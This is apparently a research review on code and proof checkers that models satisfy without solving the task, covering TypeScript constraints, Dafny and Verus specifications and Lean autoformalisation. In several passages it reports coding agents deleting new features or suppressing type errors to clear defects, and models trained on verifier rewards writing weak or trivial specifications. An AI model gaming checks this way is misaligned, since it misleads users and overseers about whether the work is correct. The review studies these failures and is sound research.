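In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) used constrained decoding to enforce the type rules of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. Types matter more than grammar because about 94% of the compile errors in their models' TypeScript came from failed type checks. In one example, CodeLlama 34B was about to pass a number to `parseInt`, a function that expects text. The software blocked the next token, and the model added `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

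The method cut compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP when models wrote new functions or translated them from Python. The number of correct programs rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for new functions and 5.0% for translations, or about 2 and 3 percentage points. It rose by 37% when models repaired code that didn't compile, a task where few programs were correct to begin with.

U can be calculated from the published counts. For new functions on HumanEval, averaged over the six models, constraints raised the share of correct programs from 57.5% to 59.3% and U from 34.9% to 38.2%. The share of newly compiling programs that were correct varied widely by model. Of the programs that constraints made compile, 17 of 26 were correct for Gemma 2 27B, compared with about 15 of 99 for the 2-billion-parameter version.

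Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, reran the method on the same six models, using 24 combinations of model, problem set and sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The constraints lowered correctness in all 24, by 1.4 to 10.0 points, and the difference was statistically significant in 22.

The two studies applied the constraints differently. Mündler and colleagues first generated programs without constraints, then used constraints to regenerate only those that failed to compile. A program that doesn't compile is always wrong, so replacing it could not reduce the number of correct programs. They chose this design to estimate what software covering all of TypeScript would achieve, because theirs covers only part of the language. This design also gave the failed programs a second attempt that the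 unconstrained method didn't get. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraints to every program, including those the model would have got right on its own.

They attribute the loss to valid programs that the constraint software rejects. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 HumanEval solutions that the TypeScript compiler accepted, and the constraint software would have rejected 982 of them. One task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. The model's unconstrained solution calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defines it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constraint software doesn't support this, so it blocked the name after the first two letters, and the model continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program passed the type check, but `isNaN` returns false for every integer, so it can't identify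 palindromes.

In other cases, the forced `isNaN` sent the model into a loop, repeating the same text until it reached the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. Biagiola and colleagues counted these timeouts as wrong. On HumanEval at the lowest temperature, 6.4% of Gemma 2 2B's constrained outputs timed out, more than its whole loss of 3.7 points. Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest of the six models, lost 10.0 points but timed out only 3.5% of the time, so timeouts explain less of its loss.

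Constraints also produced more programs that compiled but were wrong, which is more worrying than timeouts, which are at least visible. At the lowest temperature, U rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and problem set, from an average of 31.7% to 35.1%. U rose in both studies, although their results on correctness differ. Using constraints only to retry failed programs avoids losing correct ones, but it still lets more wrong programs through.

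Constraints can help a weak model considerably when the constraint software accepts every valid output. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With a complete grammar, the share of Gemma 2 2B's files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5-32B gained one percentage point, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion parameters, gained nothing because it already made almost no syntax errors. When they changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's exact matches fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, nearly all because of timeouts. The restricted grammar could still express every file, but the model had such a strong tendency to write the space that it couldn't recover when the space was forbidden.

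They also tried using the type check as a training reward, to teach the model to write code that the constraint software accepts. A solution earned 1 if it passed the check and 0 if it didn't, whether or not it solved the problem. After this training, Gemma 2 2B's compile rate on HumanEval without constraints rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but its correctness fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, so U rose from 56.1% to 65.1%. Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed, perhaps because its code already compiled 98.1% of the time.

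### Silencing the checker

A model can also remove an error by telling the checker to ignore it. In TypeScript, the comment `@ts-expect-error` stops the checker from reporting an error on the next line. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, so any bug the checker had found is still there.

Suppressing a warning can be the right choice. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) presents an agent that handles warnings from a linter, a program that looks for risky or discouraged patterns in code. The agent first decides whether a warning is a false alarm, then suppresses it or fixes the code. One warning recommended removing a private field because nothing in the class used it, but removing it would have broken the program because a library generated code that used the field. The agent classified 30.4% of 1,000 warnings from Java projects as false alarms.

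Each change then had to pass a build, a second linter run and the project's tests. Of 291 warnings the researchers checked by hand, 89.0% received a change that passed all three, and 86.3% received a correct one. If every correct change passed, W was about 3%. That is far lower than in the compiler studies, probably because resolving the warning was most of the task and the tests gave some protection against breaking anything else. Joos and colleagues didn't test the agent without these checks, so their results don't show how much the checks helped.

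*AGENTICTYPER* (Pohle, 2026) used agents to add type checking to two of a company's old JavaScript systems, which together had 81,000 lines. The agents could add type annotations but weren't allowed to change what the program did. After every edit, a script translated the code back to plain JavaScript and compared it with the original. If fixing an error required changing the program's behaviour, the agent suppressed the error and wrote a comment that either flagged a bug for a person to review or explained why the code was valid.

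The agents cleared all 633 type errors in 20 minutes, a job that had taken an experienced developer a full day. This required 383 suppression comments on average, and the agents added 26 more that they could have avoided by tracing an error to its source. A manager who saw only an error count of zero might assume the bugs were gone, though the comments at least let a reviewer find them.

Catch-all types can silence errors without leaving a suppression comment. TypeScript exempts values of type `any` from most checks, so declaring a troublesome value as `any` removes the errors about it. A stricter setting, `noImplicitAny`, reports values whose type the checker can't infer, but it accepts an explicit `any`. Pohle plans to turn on this setting in a later phase. The study covers only the first phase, so it doesn't count how often agents use catch-all types to clear errors.

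### Deleting the offending code

Coding agents can clear a rule violation by deleting the code that causes it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured how often agents delete a new feature instead of repairing it. The study used 25 proposed changes to open-source projects, each of which added a small feature with at least one planted defect. Many of the defects broke project rules, such as a ban on one part of the code importing another. Three Claude models worked on each change five times alone and five times with reports from a checker called CodeAssure. Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, and the same team built the scoring program, so the results need independent confirmation.

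Agents sometimes removed the feature even when they worked alone and received no reports from the checker. Haiku 4.5 did so in 13 of 125 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 31, and Fable 5.1, the largest model, in 44. The agents had been told to fix any problems that the change introduced, and deleting the new file literally does that.

CodeAssure also reports when an agent removes a newly added file, and Wynter ran the experiment with this deletion check on and off. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of runs that repaired the defect with code that compiles and keeps the feature. The second is the share in which the defect was gone but the feature was missing or the code didn't compile. The second figure is U for a gate that tests only for the defect.

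| Model | Alone | Reports, deletion check off | Reports, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% / 13% | 54% / 33% | 69% / 22% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% / 26% | 70% / 27% | 90% / 6% |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% / 35% | 85% / 15% | 93% / 7% |

Even with the deletion check off, the reports greatly increased the number of real repairs. With them, U more than doubled for Haiku, hardly changed for Sonnet and fell by more than half for Fable. Some of Haiku's failures were programs that a compiler would have rejected, but the agents had no compiler. The agents with reports also had different instructions and sometimes a second session, so the reports may not account for the whole difference.

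The last two columns give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the deletion check. Turning it on cut removals from 19 to 7 runs for Haiku, from 29 to 2 for Sonnet and from 17 to 0 for Fable. Most of those runs became repairs. Some of Fable's rewritten code didn't compile, and its gain in working repairs was not statistically significant.

The deletion check also has a gap, because it detects only missing or empty files. In two Python projects, the planted defect was a forbidden import that a validation function needed. Across all the experiments, agents cleared 21 such defects by deleting the function and leaving the rest of the file in place. This removed the import, but the program no longer validated its data.

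An incomplete report can also make an agent stop too early. One change added a required argument to a function but left four existing calls without it, and CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of five runs with the report, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Three calls were still broken, but CodeAssure reported nothing more. Without the report, Haiku fixed all four calls in every run. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem with or without the report by giving the argument a default value, so the old calls still worked.

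## Program verifiers and specifications that say too little

A type checker can confirm that a function returns a list of integers, but not that the list is sorted. A program verifier can prove that the list is sorted for every possible input, once somebody has written that requirement as a formal specification. The proof doesn't cover requirements that the specification leaves out.

### A sorting function and its specification

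The example below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. `Sort` inserts the numbers from a list one at a time into a new list. The listing omits the body of `Insert`.

```
predicate Sorted(a: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |a| ==> a[i] <= a[j]
}

method Insert(a: seq<int>, x: int) returns (b: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures Sorted(b)

method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
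  ensures Sorted(ys)
{
  ys := [];
  for n := 0 to |xs|
    invariant Sorted(ys)
  {
    ys := Insert(ys, xs[n]);
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must hold when the method starts, so any code that calls `Insert` has to pass it a sorted list. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when a method returns. The `invariant` line is a loop invariant, a condition that must be true before the loop starts and after every pass. Dafny can't step through a loop of unknown length, so it proves that the invariant holds at the start (an empty list is sorted) and that one pass preserves it. The invariant then also holds at the end, which proves `Sort`'s postcondition. Dafny turns each of these claims into a logical formula and sends it to an automatic solver. If the solver can't prove one, Dafny rejects the program.

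Now replace the whole body of `Sort` with the single line `ys := [];`. Dafny accepts this version, because an empty list is sorted. The specification never required the output to contain the numbers from the input. Requiring the two lists to have the same length wouldn't be enough, since a list of zeros would pass. The missing clause is:

```
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

The added clause requires every number to occur as often in the output as in the input. Dafny now rejects the one-line version, because its output violates the clause for any input that isn't empty. Dafny also rejects the real sort until the programmer adds matching clauses to the postcondition of `Insert` and to the loop invariant. It can therefore reject a correct program because the proof is missing a step.

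A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Even with both postconditions, a version of `Sort` that takes a week to finish would verify, because neither limits running time.

Experts also leave requirements out of specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification didn't require this. Other researchers wrote a small patch that stopped the code from removing duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

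### How verified code can be empty

The specification may be weak, as it was for `Sort` with only the first postcondition. In the extreme case it is vacuous, meaning that any output satisfies the postcondition, or that no input satisfies the precondition and so the proof covers nothing.

Dafny's `assume` statement also lets a program skip a proof by making the verifier treat a claim as true. After `assume false`, the verifier can prove anything, including that an empty list contains the same numbers as [3, 1]. A text search can find most such shortcuts. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) rejects any file that contains `assume` or one of three markers that exempt code from proof.

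Finally, the proof may not cover the stated requirement. Suppose a separate file defines a predicate `CorrectSort` that combines both conditions, but no postcondition of `Sort` uses it. Dafny then checks `Sort` against its own postconditions, and `CorrectSort` has no effect.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this link is missing. They reran a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula proposed in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python after it verifies. With Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 samples (99.1%), but only 1.9% of the accepted samples carried a certificate that tied the proof to a defined specification. On two harder sets of problems, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of samples, and 2.7% and 2.3% of those accepted carried such a certificate.

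To count as tied, a method needs at least one postcondition that names a predicate or function from the accompanying specification file. This checks only the text, not what the predicate means. If that file defined `Sorted`, the one-line `Sort` that returns an empty list would pass, while a correct `Sort` that wrote out both conditions in full instead of naming a predicate would fail.

A sample that fails this check can therefore still be a correct program, and most were. Of the 1,625 accepted samples, 1,519 passed HumanEval's standard tests, so W was 6.5%. On a larger test set for the same problems, W was about 22%. Samples with any postcondition passed the standard tests less often than those without (80.2% against 94.2%), perhaps because the model wrote postconditions for the harder problems.

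The 1.9% figure shows how little Dafny had proved about these programs. Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had no postcondition, and neither does the worked example in the pipeline's prompt. The example lists expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. For most samples, Dafny had proved little more than that the code finishes and avoids errors such as reading past the end of a list.

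Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own pipeline, which rejects any component without the link to a specification. On one set of Rust problems, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts verified in full, and 124 of those failed hidden tests, which gives a W of 11.5% and a U of 6.0%. On another set, 229 of 1,545 verified attempts failed, for a W of 14.8% and a U of 3.3%. Faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests may explain some of these failures.

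The specification was often wrong even when the program was right. On the second set, 1,316 attempts had verified and passed the tests, but only 535 (40.7%) passed further checks that compared their preconditions with the intended ones and ran their postconditions on known right and wrong outputs. All these results are counts of what the verifier accepted, so they don't show whether access to the verifier changed the number of errors.

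### When the model writes the specification

A model that writes its own specification can make the proof easier by requiring less of the program. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) show this happening during training. They gave small Qwen models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Dafny programs without specifications, and the models had to write the specifications and loop invariants. After initial training on examples, some models earned a reward for valid syntax and for passing the verifier. Others earned a further reward if Dafny could prove their specification at least as strong as a reference specification.

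One program searches a grid for a princess, marked "p", and returns her position. The reference specification requires the returned cell to contain a "p". A model trained on the verifier's verdict wrote a specification that required only that each coordinate lie between -1 and the edge of the grid, so a program that always returned the top left corner would also pass verification. The model with the extra reward wrote one that required the returned cell to contain a "p", or the grid to contain none if the program returned -1 for both coordinates. This specification is stronger than the reference, which covers only grids with a princess.

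In the table below, an accepted specification counts as an undetected error if Dafny couldn't prove it at least as strong as the reference.

| Model and training | Accepted | Accepted and at least as strong | U | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, examples only | 48.0% | 26.6% | 21.4% | 45% |
| 3 billion, verifier reward | 85.2% | 30.7% | 54.5% | 64% |
| 3 billion, verifier and strength reward | 75.0% | 44.7% | 30.3% | 40% |
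| 14 billion, examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 28.7% | 46% |
| 14 billion, verifier reward | 92.6% | 37.3% | 55.3% | 60% |
| 14 billion, verifier and strength reward | 85.9% | 55.3% | 30.6% | 36% |

For the smaller model, the verifier reward raised acceptance by 37 points but the share of sufficiently strong specifications by only 4, and U more than doubled. Adding the strength reward lowered acceptance somewhat and removed much of the harm. The comparison between the two rewards is good evidence that the rewards caused these differences, because the models and tasks were the same. The references are less reliable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and nobody checked each one by hand.

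Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of the 3-billion-parameter model. In 60 of them (52%) the specification was weak, in 51 (44%) Dafny couldn't verify it, and in 4 (3%) it was trivial, such as `ensures true`. The weak group includes cases where the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons, so 52% may be too high. This model had also trained with the strength reward, which would have discouraged trivial specifications. Models trained only on the verifier's result sometimes wrote postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"`.

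Trivial specifications are also rare without that reward. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five general-purpose models write specifications and proofs for 762 functions in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Verus accepted 7,081 results that contained the given function, and 104 of those (1.5%) had a vacuous precondition or postcondition.

Weak specifications were much more common. One function had to return the shortest list in a collection. The model's postcondition required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still satisfy the postcondition.

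Wang and colleagues checked each accepted result for vacuous conditions, tested its specification on concrete inputs and outputs, and compared the specification with a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. At least one check flagged another 53.5%, and the rest were inconclusive.

The comparison flags any difference from the reference, including extra guarantees, so it doesn't show that more than half of the specifications required too little. Of the 3,765 specifications it flagged, 1,599 were provably at least as strong as their references. Overall, 69.4% of the accepted specifications were at least as strong, so W is about 31% if it counts only specifications that are too weak. Some of that 31% may be adequate specifications for which Verus failed to find the proof.

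Acceptance was still informative. Verus could prove 46.8% of the accepted specifications equivalent to their references, compared with 14.5% of those whose own proofs had failed. But acceptance rates were a poor way to compare systems. When two rival systems, StarVerus and VeruSAGE, used the same model, StarVerus's acceptance rate was 20.6 percentage points higher, yet the two were within half a point of each other on every comparison with the references. The study did not test models working without a verifier.

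### Testing the strength of a specification

A developer can test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. The altered program is called a mutant, and a strong specification should make the verifier reject it. The one-line `Sort` is a mutant that the verifier accepts under the first postcondition but rejects under the second. Some alterations don't change what a program does, however, and the verifier is right to accept those. For 324 Dafny methods, Silva and colleagues had no firmer evidence than mutation results. Of these methods, 72 later proved to have strong specifications, yet the verifier had accepted at least one harmless mutant for 61 of them. A rule that treated any accepted mutant as a sign of weakness would have wrongly classed those 61 specifications as weak.

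Instead of searching for mutants, one can prove that a new specification is at least as strong as a reference specification. The new specification must accept every input that the reference accepts, and its postcondition must imply the reference's postcondition. A specification of `Sort` that only requires the output to be sorted fails, because a sorted output may not contain the same numbers as the input. Unlike a set of test cases, the proof covers all inputs. When Wang and colleagues weakened 415 postconditions, their test cases caught 334 and missed most of the others because no case tested the missing condition.

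But the reference may be wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them probably defective. One of the 36, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications for this task included that requirement, and all had failed the comparison. After the researchers corrected the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it.

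DafnyCert judges the strength of a specification without needing a reference. It calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. For either verdict, DafnyCert produces a certificate that anyone can recheck with Dafny.

A certificate of strength is a small program that calls the method twice on the same input and asserts that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only the method's specification, not its body, when it checks a call, so it can prove the results equal only if the specification allows only one result for each input. `Sort` with both postconditions meets this condition, because any given numbers have only one sorted order.

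A certificate of weakness contains a second implementation that satisfies the same specification, and an input on which it and the original give different results. One method in the study computes how many rungs a ladder needs so that no gap exceeds a given distance. Its specification was labelled strong in its source benchmark, but the only postcondition required the answer to be non-negative. DafnyCert replaced the body with `result := 0`, which verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

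Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for all 3,910 verified methods they took from two benchmarks. DafnyCert produced 91% of the certificates automatically, and a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote nearly all the rest. Every certificate had to pass the same checks, so the researchers didn't have to trust the agent. They found 3,323 weak specifications (85%) and 587 strong ones. The larger benchmark includes many specifications that its creators meant to be weak, so the 85% figure isn't an estimate of how often models write weak ones.

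In single-method files from the larger benchmark, a model had labelled 359 specifications strong, but 252 of them were weak. People had labelled the smaller benchmark more accurately, but 19 of the roughly 185 specifications they considered strong were also weak.

A strong specification can still be wrong. One that requires descending order allows only one output, but it is wrong if the user wanted ascending order. In the smaller benchmark, one method's specification fixed a single behaviour that didn't match the task description. If a user wants any one route between two places, a correct specification should allow several answers, so a weak specification isn't always a mistake. DafnyCert can show how much freedom a specification leaves, but only somebody who knows the task can judge whether it is too much.

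### Specifications fixed in advance

If people settle the specification before the model starts, the model can't weaken it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write the code and the proof for the 10,868 that passed quality checks, a task the paper calls vericoding. A model usually had five attempts and saw the error messages between them, and a separate check looked for known ways to bypass the proof. The models available in 2025 succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks.

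These rates measure how often a model met the formal specification, which isn't always the same as doing the task. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of specifications that a model had translated between languages and found that a handful allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost conditions in translation, and others had been incomplete when people first wrote them. In the basic form of the task, the model isn't given a plain-language description, so it may have no way to tell that something is missing.

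AxDafny lets a model revise its work up to 20 times using Dafny's error messages. Its developers tested it on 250 competition problems with fixed specifications. The system checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still in the file, so that the model can't weaken the specification by removing or changing them. That check alone would still let the model add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, so a second model looks for other forms of cheating, and the benchmark's rules forbid any change to the specification.

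AxDafny verified 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5 without feedback. Part of this gain may come from the extra attempts and the choice of model, since the AxDafny experiments used either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's original tests. Only 38 of the 127 passed. Of the other 89, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, so none failed by giving a wrong answer.

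If the task includes the competition's time and memory limits, W is 70%. If the task is only to give correct answers, the tests found no errors, although a program that runs out of time may never reach a case it would get wrong. This closely matches what the specifications covered, which was correctness but not speed. Some of the slowness came from the translation into Python. The single-attempt programs didn't go through these tests, so we can't tell from the study whether feedback made verified programs slower.

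Keeping the specifications fixed worked well here partly because the developers had already checked them. A reviewing model flagged 14 of the 250 for errors in meaning, and the developers corrected those 14 before the experiment.

Training can teach a model to exploit specifications that nobody has checked carefully. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded open-weight models for verified Dafny programs, using fixed specifications derived from a set of programming problems. The average verification reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the rise came from programs that exploited weak specifications without solving the intended problem. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its work after seeing the verifier's errors. The share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The difference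 between the two gains doesn't show how much of the first came from exploitation, because both the tasks and the training method changed.

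## Mathematical statements that compile and mean something else

A mathematical proof, like the proofs about programs above, is only as good as the statement it proves. When a model translates a textbook theorem into a proof language, it usually writes that statement itself. Researchers call this translation autoformalisation, and call a formal statement faithful if it means the same as the informal one.

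### From a theorem to a Lean statement

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the extreme value theorem as their example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. In Lean, the theorem looks like this:

```
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
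    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

`K` is a set of real numbers and `f` is a function on the real numbers. The three hypotheses, in round brackets, are that `K` is compact, `K` is not empty, and `f` is continuous on `K`. The conclusion, on the third line, is that there is a single point `x` in `K` where `f` is at least as large as at every other point `y` in `K`. `sorry` stands in for the missing proof.

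The statement compiles if Lean can parse it, find every name in it, and give every expression a type that fits. Most of the names come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Lean warns about `sorry`, the placeholder for the missing proof, but accepts the theorem anyway, so a statement can compile without being true.

Without the hypothesis that `K` is not empty, the statement still compiles, but it is false and therefore unprovable, because the conclusion requires a point in `K` and the empty set has none. The English sentence doesn't mention this hypothesis either, since mathematicians take it for granted, so a word-for-word translation produces the false version.

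Another change is to swap the quantifiers, so that the conclusion reads `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. This also compiles, but it only requires that for each `y` there is some `x` where `f` is at least as large, so choosing `x = y` proves it in one line. The proof doesn't need `K` to be compact or `f` to be continuous. For example, the function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but it satisfies this conclusion.

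Trying to prove a statement can therefore expose a dropped hypothesis but not a swapped quantifier that makes the theorem trivial. Mohammad and Sheikh measured this on 2,183 Lean statements, more than half of which they had altered by fixed rules. Compiling caught 11.4% of the altered statements and automatic proof attempts caught 41.2%, with at most 3% of the faithful statements wrongly flagged. (The abstract gives 41.2% as the figure for compiling, but the results table gives it for provability.) F is therefore about 89% for compiling and 59% for provability. Proof attempts caught 62% of the dropped hypotheses and 46% of the quantifier changes. A language model judge caught 63.3% of all the alterations.

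Their own method caught 89.6%. It generates claims that the theorem should imply and claims that should imply the theorem, then uses Lean to test whether the same implications hold for the formal statement. The method still depends on a language model to decide what the theorem should imply.

### Textbook theorems

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often models produce such errors in *Beyond Compilation*. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Their main system was an agent, built on GPT-5.2, that could search Mathlib, request drafts from a specialised model, and revise its work after reading Lean's error messages. Of the agent's 227 Lean statements, 198 (87.2%) compiled.

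The textbooks contain no Lean code to compare with, so two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each compiling statement from 0 to 10 for faithfulness. A statement needed at least 9 from both to pass. Only 131 (57.7%) passed, and another 67 compiled but failed the grading.

Three blinded human reviewers then graded all 67. The majority confirmed 54 as unfaithful and judged the other 13 faithful. An expert also checked 70 statements that both judges had accepted and found 67 faithful. If the same proportion holds for all 131 accepted statements, about 60 of the 227 statements were undetected errors. That gives a U of about 26% and a W of about 30%.

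According to one textbook statement, a non-empty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The author assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. The agent's translation left out this assumption, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity, so the formal theorem is false. The error is easy to miss. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10, and the other two reviewers gave it 5 and 2.

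### What compiler messages changed

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with every combination of its three tools. In the table, U is the number of statements that compiled but that the judges rejected, some of them by mistake. Each cell gives the figure without compiler feedback, then with it.

| Other tools | Compiles (%) | Accepted by judges (%) | U (%) | W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 → 89.4 | 19.8 → 55.9 | 4.0 → 33.5 | 16.7 → 37.4 |
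| Drafts | 28.6 → 91.2 | 24.7 → 53.7 | 4.0 → 37.4 | 13.8 → 41.1 |
| Search | 48.0 → 83.3 | 35.2 → 58.1 | 12.8 → 25.1 | 26.6 → 30.2 |
| Drafts and search | 53.3 → 87.2 | 37.0 → 57.7 | 16.3 → 29.5 | 30.6 → 33.8 |

On average, feedback made another 49 of every 100 statements compile. The judges accepted 27 of those as faithful and rejected 22. So feedback greatly increased the number of faithful statements, but it also widened the gap between the number that compile and the number that are faithful.

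Feedback did less harm when the agent could also search, raising W by only 3 or 4 points instead of more than 20. The agent also ran the compiler about 30% less often with search. The search tool shows the model how Mathlib defines its terms, so the model probably has less need to try variations until one compiles.

The runs with feedback also allowed repeated attempts, and no comparison run let the model retry without seeing the messages. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) comes closer to such a control by comparing two existing methods that revise a draft repeatedly: Self-Refine, which doesn't use the prover's feedback, and Reflexion, which does.

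On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, Lean accepted 56.8% of the formalisations from Self-Refine and 86.3% from Reflexion. The share that were both accepted and faithful rose from 50.9% to 72.0%, and the share accepted but unfaithful (U) rose from 5.9% to 14.3%. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, acceptance rose from 82.1% to 95.9% and U rose from 5.0% to 20.9%, while the accepted and faithful share fell from 77.1% to 75.0%, which may be noise. These figures don't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two methods differ in other ways and the model that wrote the formalisations also judged whether they were faithful. But extra attempts alone can't easily explain the figures.

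Xu and colleagues also explained how revision can spoil a formalisation that was already faithful. If it passes every check, the loop returns it unchanged. If a check rejects it, perhaps over a name that Lean doesn't recognise, the model revises it and may change its meaning. Their system included judges that looked for such changes, but it kept any revision that produced fewer kinds of prover error, so it sometimes kept a change of meaning that the judges had flagged.

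Models also write unfaithful statements without feedback. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model trained for this kind of translation, wrote a single draft of each statement without seeing any messages, and its gap was still 21.2 points.

Newer models do far better on the same textbooks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements in a single draft with no tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each and rejected 54 compiling statements in total. Two other models reviewed those rejections, classed only 4 as translation errors, and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. One of the reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5, was checking some of its own work. Nobody reviewed the accepted statements. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

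A fixed judge becomes less useful as the statements improve. Suppose it rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the compiling statements are wrong, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8% and the measured gap consists mostly of the judge's mistakes.

### Five guards in a row

A developer who notices unfaithful files getting through can add further checks. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this while building a system that translates the theorems in a mathematics article into Lean and then checks whether they are new. Each time Porto closed one gap, another kind of bad file compiled:

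1. In the first run, all five files were empty. An empty file contains no errors, so it compiles. Porto then required at least one substantial declaration, such as a definition or a theorem.
2. The model wrote a definition with no content. An article about congruent numbers (whole numbers that are the area of a right triangle with rational sides) produced a file that defined the term simply as `True`. Porto changed the prompt to forbid such placeholders.
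3. For the same article, the model now wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem.
4. A file contained a theorem, but a definition it relied on had `sorry` where its content should have been. A check for `sorry` catches this only if it looks inside the definitions.
5. The article's theorem claimed that two conditions were equivalent. The model's version claimed only that one implied the other, so half the theorem was missing.

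Simple rules about the Lean file can catch the first four, but not the fifth. Many good theorems state an implication in only one direction, and nothing in the file indicates that this one should state both, so someone has to compare the theorem with the article.

Porto then tried ten articles. Seven produced files that compiled, and Porto judged four of those files faithful. The sample is tiny and Porto was the only reviewer. All four faithful files came from articles that Porto had also used to choose the model, and the three files from other articles were all judged unfaithful.

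Porto concludes that human review is unavoidable, which is right if a team needs a guarantee that its statements are faithful. But the judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues caught most unfaithful statements, so a team without enough reviewers can still use such judges to reduce the number that get through.

### When the loop corrects a student's mistake

Correcting a slip during translation does no harm in most autoformalisation, but in teaching it defeats the purpose, because the student needs to learn about the mistake. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system for a university linear algebra course in which students write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The system translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it, and shows the student an English version of the Lean statement, with a green mark if the proof succeeded.

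In one study, 23 students submitted 137 proofs containing 1,038 correct steps and 117 incorrect ones. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of the correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of the incorrect ones (18.8%).

Guo and colleagues trace 12 of the 22 to the compiler loop. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match. In Lean, the size of a matrix is part of its type, so a statement containing that product doesn't compile. The loop sent the error back to the model, which inserted the missing transpose, and the corrected statement compiled. The model had instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but no faithful translation of a step like this compiles. The system should have stopped and shown the student the error.

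Lean was very reliable, so the weak point here was translation. When the translation preserved a mistake, the system accepted the faulty step only once, after misclassifying it as a known fact that needed no proof.

Students often noticed that the English version differed from what they had written, and in 11 rounds of revision this helped them find their own mistake. Three times they didn't notice an unfaithful translation, and each time the next revision was wasted. They tended to look first at the steps with error messages and skip the green ones. The study didn't test a version without the compiler loop, so we can see from it how the loop does harm but not how many errors it adds overall.

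### Where the errors enter

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open research problems. The collection's maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics, and sorted them by where the error began.

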